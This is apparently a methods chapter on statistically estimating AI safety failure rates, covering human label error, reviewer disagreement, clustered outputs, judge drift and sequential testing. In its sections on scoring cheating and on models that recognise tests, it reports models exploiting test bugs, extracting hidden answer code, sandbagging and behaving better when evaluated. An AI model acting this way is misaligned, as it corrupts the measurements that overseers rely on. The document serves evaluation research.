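When people label a fresh random sample of the target model's outputs, the doubly robust estimator needs no assumption about the judge's error rates. It corrects the judge's verdicts towards the labels people would have given the same outputs. Errors in the human labels, in the definition of a failure or in how the evaluator collected the outputs therefore remain in the estimate, and the confidence interval usually does not account for them.

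### Wrong human labels

So far we have treated the human label as the truth. Suppose instead that reviewers miss one failure in five and never mark a harmless output as a failure. If 5% of outputs are failures, reviewers who labelled every output would report 4%, so the estimator converges to 4%. With 500 random labels and no judge, the usual interval still contains the true 5% in about 70% of studies, because it is wide. With 5,000 labels, the interval is narrower and contains the true rate in only about 6% of studies.

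In general, the estimate converges to the value given by the flag-rate formula, with the reviewers' error rates in place of the judge's. As with a judge, false alarms matter most when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as failures, a true failure rate of 5% is estimated as about 6%, and a true rate of 0.1% as about 1.1%. A better judge doesn't correct the reviewers' errors. If it flags a real failure that the reviewer missed, the residual is −1, and the correction subtracts that failure as if it were a false alarm.

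In the first round of FAR.AI's labelling, the red team marked 5 of 100 randomly drawn GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the automatic scorers had passed. When Timm and colleagues had these responses relabelled blind, the second reviewers reversed all five jailbreak labels. An estimate based on the first labels would have put the jailbreak rate at about 5%, although the sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks.

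Two of the labellers independently labelled a fifth of the full sample and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.) With about 43% of responses marked as jailbreaks, this kappa still implies that they disagreed on roughly one response in ten.

An evaluator can correct ordinary labels by having a panel of experts relabel a random subsample of the labelled outputs, including those on which the judge and reviewer agreed. The evaluator then applies the doubly robust formula a second time, with the ordinary labels in place of the judge's verdicts. The accuracy of the result still depends on the accuracy of the panel's labels.

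### When reviewers disagree

Some outputs may have no agreed correct label for the estimator to recover. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, had raters label 525 pairs of prompt and response as harmful or safe. The raters disagreed on 143 pairs (27.2%) and labeled 17.5% of the rest harmful. A fifth rater then settled the disputes, calling 57 of the disputed pairs harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. Counting every disputed pair as safe would have given 12.8%, and counting them all as harmful 40%. The sampling error of a rate near 24% from 525 independent labels is only about 3.6 points either way, so the rule for settling disputes can change the rate much more than sampling error does.

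Majority votes remove some of this noise. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people labelled each response in a set written to fall near the line between safe and unsafe. Individual raters matched the benchmark's own labels 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched them 82.7% of the time. If raters had disagreed with those labels independently, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time, so on some responses most raters probably had the same objection to the label. A language model generated the labels, and the majority may well have been right where it disagreed with them.

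Borderline cases overstate how much annotators disagree in a typical evaluation. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators changed 27.5% of the safety labels on a set of prompts drawn from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Using a language model for the trusted label doesn't avoid disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public dataset.

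Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide, because they may accept its mistakes. The best available measurement of this effect comes from machine translation, where *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) gave reviewers earlier annotations with false errors planted among them. The median reviewer left 8.8% of the planted errors unchanged for one language pair and 13.5% for another. If safety reviewers accepted 10% of the judge's mistakes in the running example, they would confirm about 50 false alarms and 10 misses, and the estimate would average 5.4% instead of 5%. This bias is 10% of the judge's own bias of 3.75 points. The interval would also be slightly narrower, because copied mistakes produce residuals of zero.

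### Disputes over what counts as success

Careful reviewers who apply different definitions estimate different quantities. The largest recent example is a capability estimate, the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

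| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval in the first row does not account for any of that difference. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that the suite has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

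A plain success rate also depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails on 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. Dropping them changes the population to the tasks on which the model did not cheat. In METR's case, dropping cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

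The choice of rule can also change a ranking, because models differ so much in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates also depend on the tasks and on how cheating is defined. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% for a similar behaviour on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

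A measured failure rate can also depend on how strict the written safety policy is. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used agent transcripts that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of transcripts, so the choice of standard could move a failure rate by up to ten percentage points. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of judges' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, although the sample was chosen to contain many ambiguous cases.

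The trusted measurement can also contain undisputed errors. METR's horizons depend on how long people took on each task, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons allowing for error in those times. Random error widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate. Comparisons between models can likewise remain valid despite a bad definition, if it affects the models equally.

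Evaluators should therefore fix the scoring rule before seeing results and publish the estimate under each serious alternative rule. These steps will matter more as tests move away from tasks that a program can score. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers decided whether the designs were useful.

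### Outputs that are not independent

Suppose the 500 labelled outputs are ten responses to each of 50 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, so the tenth response adds less information than the first. If m is the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt is c, the variance of the failure rate is the usual one multiplied by

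1 + (m − 1) × c.

This factor is called the design effect. With m = 10 and c = 0.3 it is 3.7, so the standard error is √3.7, or about 1.9, times the naive one. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error rises from 0.97 to 1.87 percentage points, and the interval widens from 3.1%–6.9% to 1.3%–8.7%. The naive interval would contain the true rate in only about 69% of studies.

The 500 labels give the same precision as 135 independent labels. More responses to the same prompts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 50/0.3, or 167, independent labels. One response to each of 500 different prompts would give 500 independent labels.

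A clustered standard error allows for the dependence without an estimate of c. The evaluator averages the contributions to the doubly robust formula within each prompt, takes the standard deviation of the 50 averages and divides it by √50. If prompts have unequal numbers of responses, the evaluator instead adds up each prompt's deviations from the overall estimate, squares the 50 sums, adds the squares, and divides the square root of the total by the number of outputs. The standard error depends on the correlation between contributions, not between labels. A judge that identifies which prompts cause failures reduces this correlation, but it can remain high if the judge grades every response to certain prompts wrongly.

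The evaluator can instead resample by prompt. This means drawing 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the outputs, verdicts and labels for each, and recomputing the whole estimate, including the weight on the judge. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Weng and colleagues had several verdicts on each transcript, so they used a refined version of this method, with 10,000 resamples. Both methods need a reasonable number of prompts, and neither works well if two or three prompts produce nearly all the failures.

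Attack templates and reviewers also create clusters. Requests built from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and labels from one reviewer tend to share that reviewer's strictness. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, three annotators read the same 76 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe, and they relabelled 5, 7 and 15 as safe. Suppose five reviewers label 100 outputs each, and differences in strictness alone make the failure rates they report vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This adds a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 percentage points, to the average rate, and having each reviewer label more outputs doesn't reduce it.

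The right cluster depends on the rate the evaluator wants to estimate. If that is the rate on these 50 prompts alone, as with a fixed benchmark, differences between prompts are not sampling error. The standard error is then 0.82 points, less than the naive figure, but the result applies only to these prompts.

### Judges that change or are manipulated

A judge's verdicts can change even when the outputs it grades don't. When Weng and colleagues repeated identical prompts to four small judges, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed. Moving the exceptions in the written policy to the front, without changing its meaning, flipped up to a further 9.1% of verdicts. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such increase from the reordering. Providers can also update the model behind a judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that automated verdicts can be flipped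 while the harmful content stays in place.

Fresh random labels keep the estimate valid in all these cases, because the judge's current errors occur in the same proportion among the labelled outputs as among the rest. The table compares estimates made with fresh labels to estimates that reuse the old correction of 3.75 points from the running example. The true failure rate is 5% throughout, and the fresh estimate uses 500 labels and the best weight on the judge's verdict.

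| Judge's sensitivity and specificity now | Average estimate, old correction | Average estimate, fresh labels | Standard error, fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% (unchanged) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.80 points |
| 80% and 93% (more false alarms) | 6.9% | 5.0% | 0.84 points |
| 20% and 95% (most failures hidden) | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0.97 points |

In the bottom row the judge has become almost useless, and the estimate is only as precise as one from human labels alone. It would be slightly less precise if the labelling rates had been chosen to suit the old judge. With 157 labels on flagged outputs and 343 on passed ones, the standard error would be 1.04 points instead of the planned 0.63, because most failures would now be among the thinly sampled passed outputs.

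The guarantee requires the same version of the judge on labelled and unlabelled outputs. If the evaluator scored the labelled outputs before an update and the rest after it, the residuals would measure the old version's errors, while most of the verdicts would come from the new one. With the change in the middle row and raw verdicts, the estimate would again be nearly two points too high. Rescoring everything with one version fixes this and takes little work compared with labelling. The reviewers must also recognise the harm that the judge overlooked, or the human labels will contain the same error.

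### Models that behave differently when tested

A random sample of test outputs represents the test. If a model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves better as a result, a perfect estimate of its failure rate in the test will be too low for deployment. Suppose it recognises the test in a share q of outputs, fails at a rate e on those, and fails on the others at the rate d that would apply in deployment. The evaluation then measures

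q × e + (1 − q) × d.

If a model recognises q = 50% of its tests, and its failure rate is e = 2% when it recognises a test and d = 8% in deployment and on the other tests, the evaluation gives a failure rate of 5%. Reweighting can correct for a difference in topic or length, but not for this error, because nobody reliably observes which outputs came from a model that had recognised the test. The evaluator can still bound the error, since e cannot be negative and d is therefore at most the measured rate divided by 1 − q. A measured rate of 5% is compatible with a deployment rate of up to 10% if the model recognises half of the tests, and up to 50% if it recognises nine in ten.

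Published evidence shows that the concern is realistic but gives little basis for choosing q. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning during its tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. Such underperformance would have made its measured capabilities too low. A year later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not estimate how often this happened or how much it changed the results.

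A model's reasoning shows that it recognized a test only if the model writes this down. METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it may have learned to evade detection, and that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Comparing outputs that mention a test with outputs that don't cannot reliably show how recognition affects behavior, because the more artificial prompts may also be the more harmful ones. After release, a developer can have people label a random sample of outputs from real use, which measures behavior in deployment directly. Before release, the evaluator can make tests more realistic, but the estimate still applies only to the conditions of those tests.

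### Looking at the results repeatedly

The usual 95% interval assumes that the evaluator decided in advance how many outputs to label. Suppose a new model fails 5% of the time, the same rate as its predecessor, and the developer hopes to show a difference. The evaluator labels 100 outputs at a time, computes an interval from all the labels so far after each batch, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 5%. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true rate, so the chance that at least one does so grows with the number of batches. It is about 14% with up to five batches, 25% with up to 20, and 37% with up to 100. With no limit on the number of batches, the evaluator is certain to eventually report a false difference.

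If the number of looks is fixed beforehand, wider intervals solve the problem. For five looks, 99% intervals are enough, because each has a 1% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. Each interval then extends 2.58 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. An exact calculation for equally spaced looks reduces this to 2.41.

Anytime-valid intervals allow any number of looks and any reason for stopping. They hold simultaneously: in at least 95% of studies, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. One way to build them starts with a running score for a single candidate rate, say 8%. The score begins at 1. Each labelled failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.08 = 0.625, and each non-failure by 0.95/0.92 = 1.033, so it grows when failures are rarer than 8%. If the true rate is 8%, the average multiplier is

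0.08 × 0.625 + 0.92 × 1.033 = 1,

and the expected score stays at 1 whenever the evaluator stops. A non-negative score with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check it after every label and reject 8% as soon as it gets there. For a model that truly fails 5% of the time, this takes about 430 labels on average. Repeating the procedure for every candidate rate, with scores that also grow when failures are more common than the candidate, leaves an interval of rates that have not been rejected.

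The same idea works for the doubly robust estimate if the evaluator fixes each output's prediction and labelling probability before seeing its label, as in active sampling. However, even when tuned to be narrowest at 500 labels, a standard large-sample version extends about 3.04 standard errors to either side, so it is 55% wider than the usual interval. Matching the usual width would take about 2.4 times as many human labels. Planned looks at the data are therefore better for an evaluator who can commit to a handful of them, and anytime-valid intervals are better kept for monitoring that has no fixed end.
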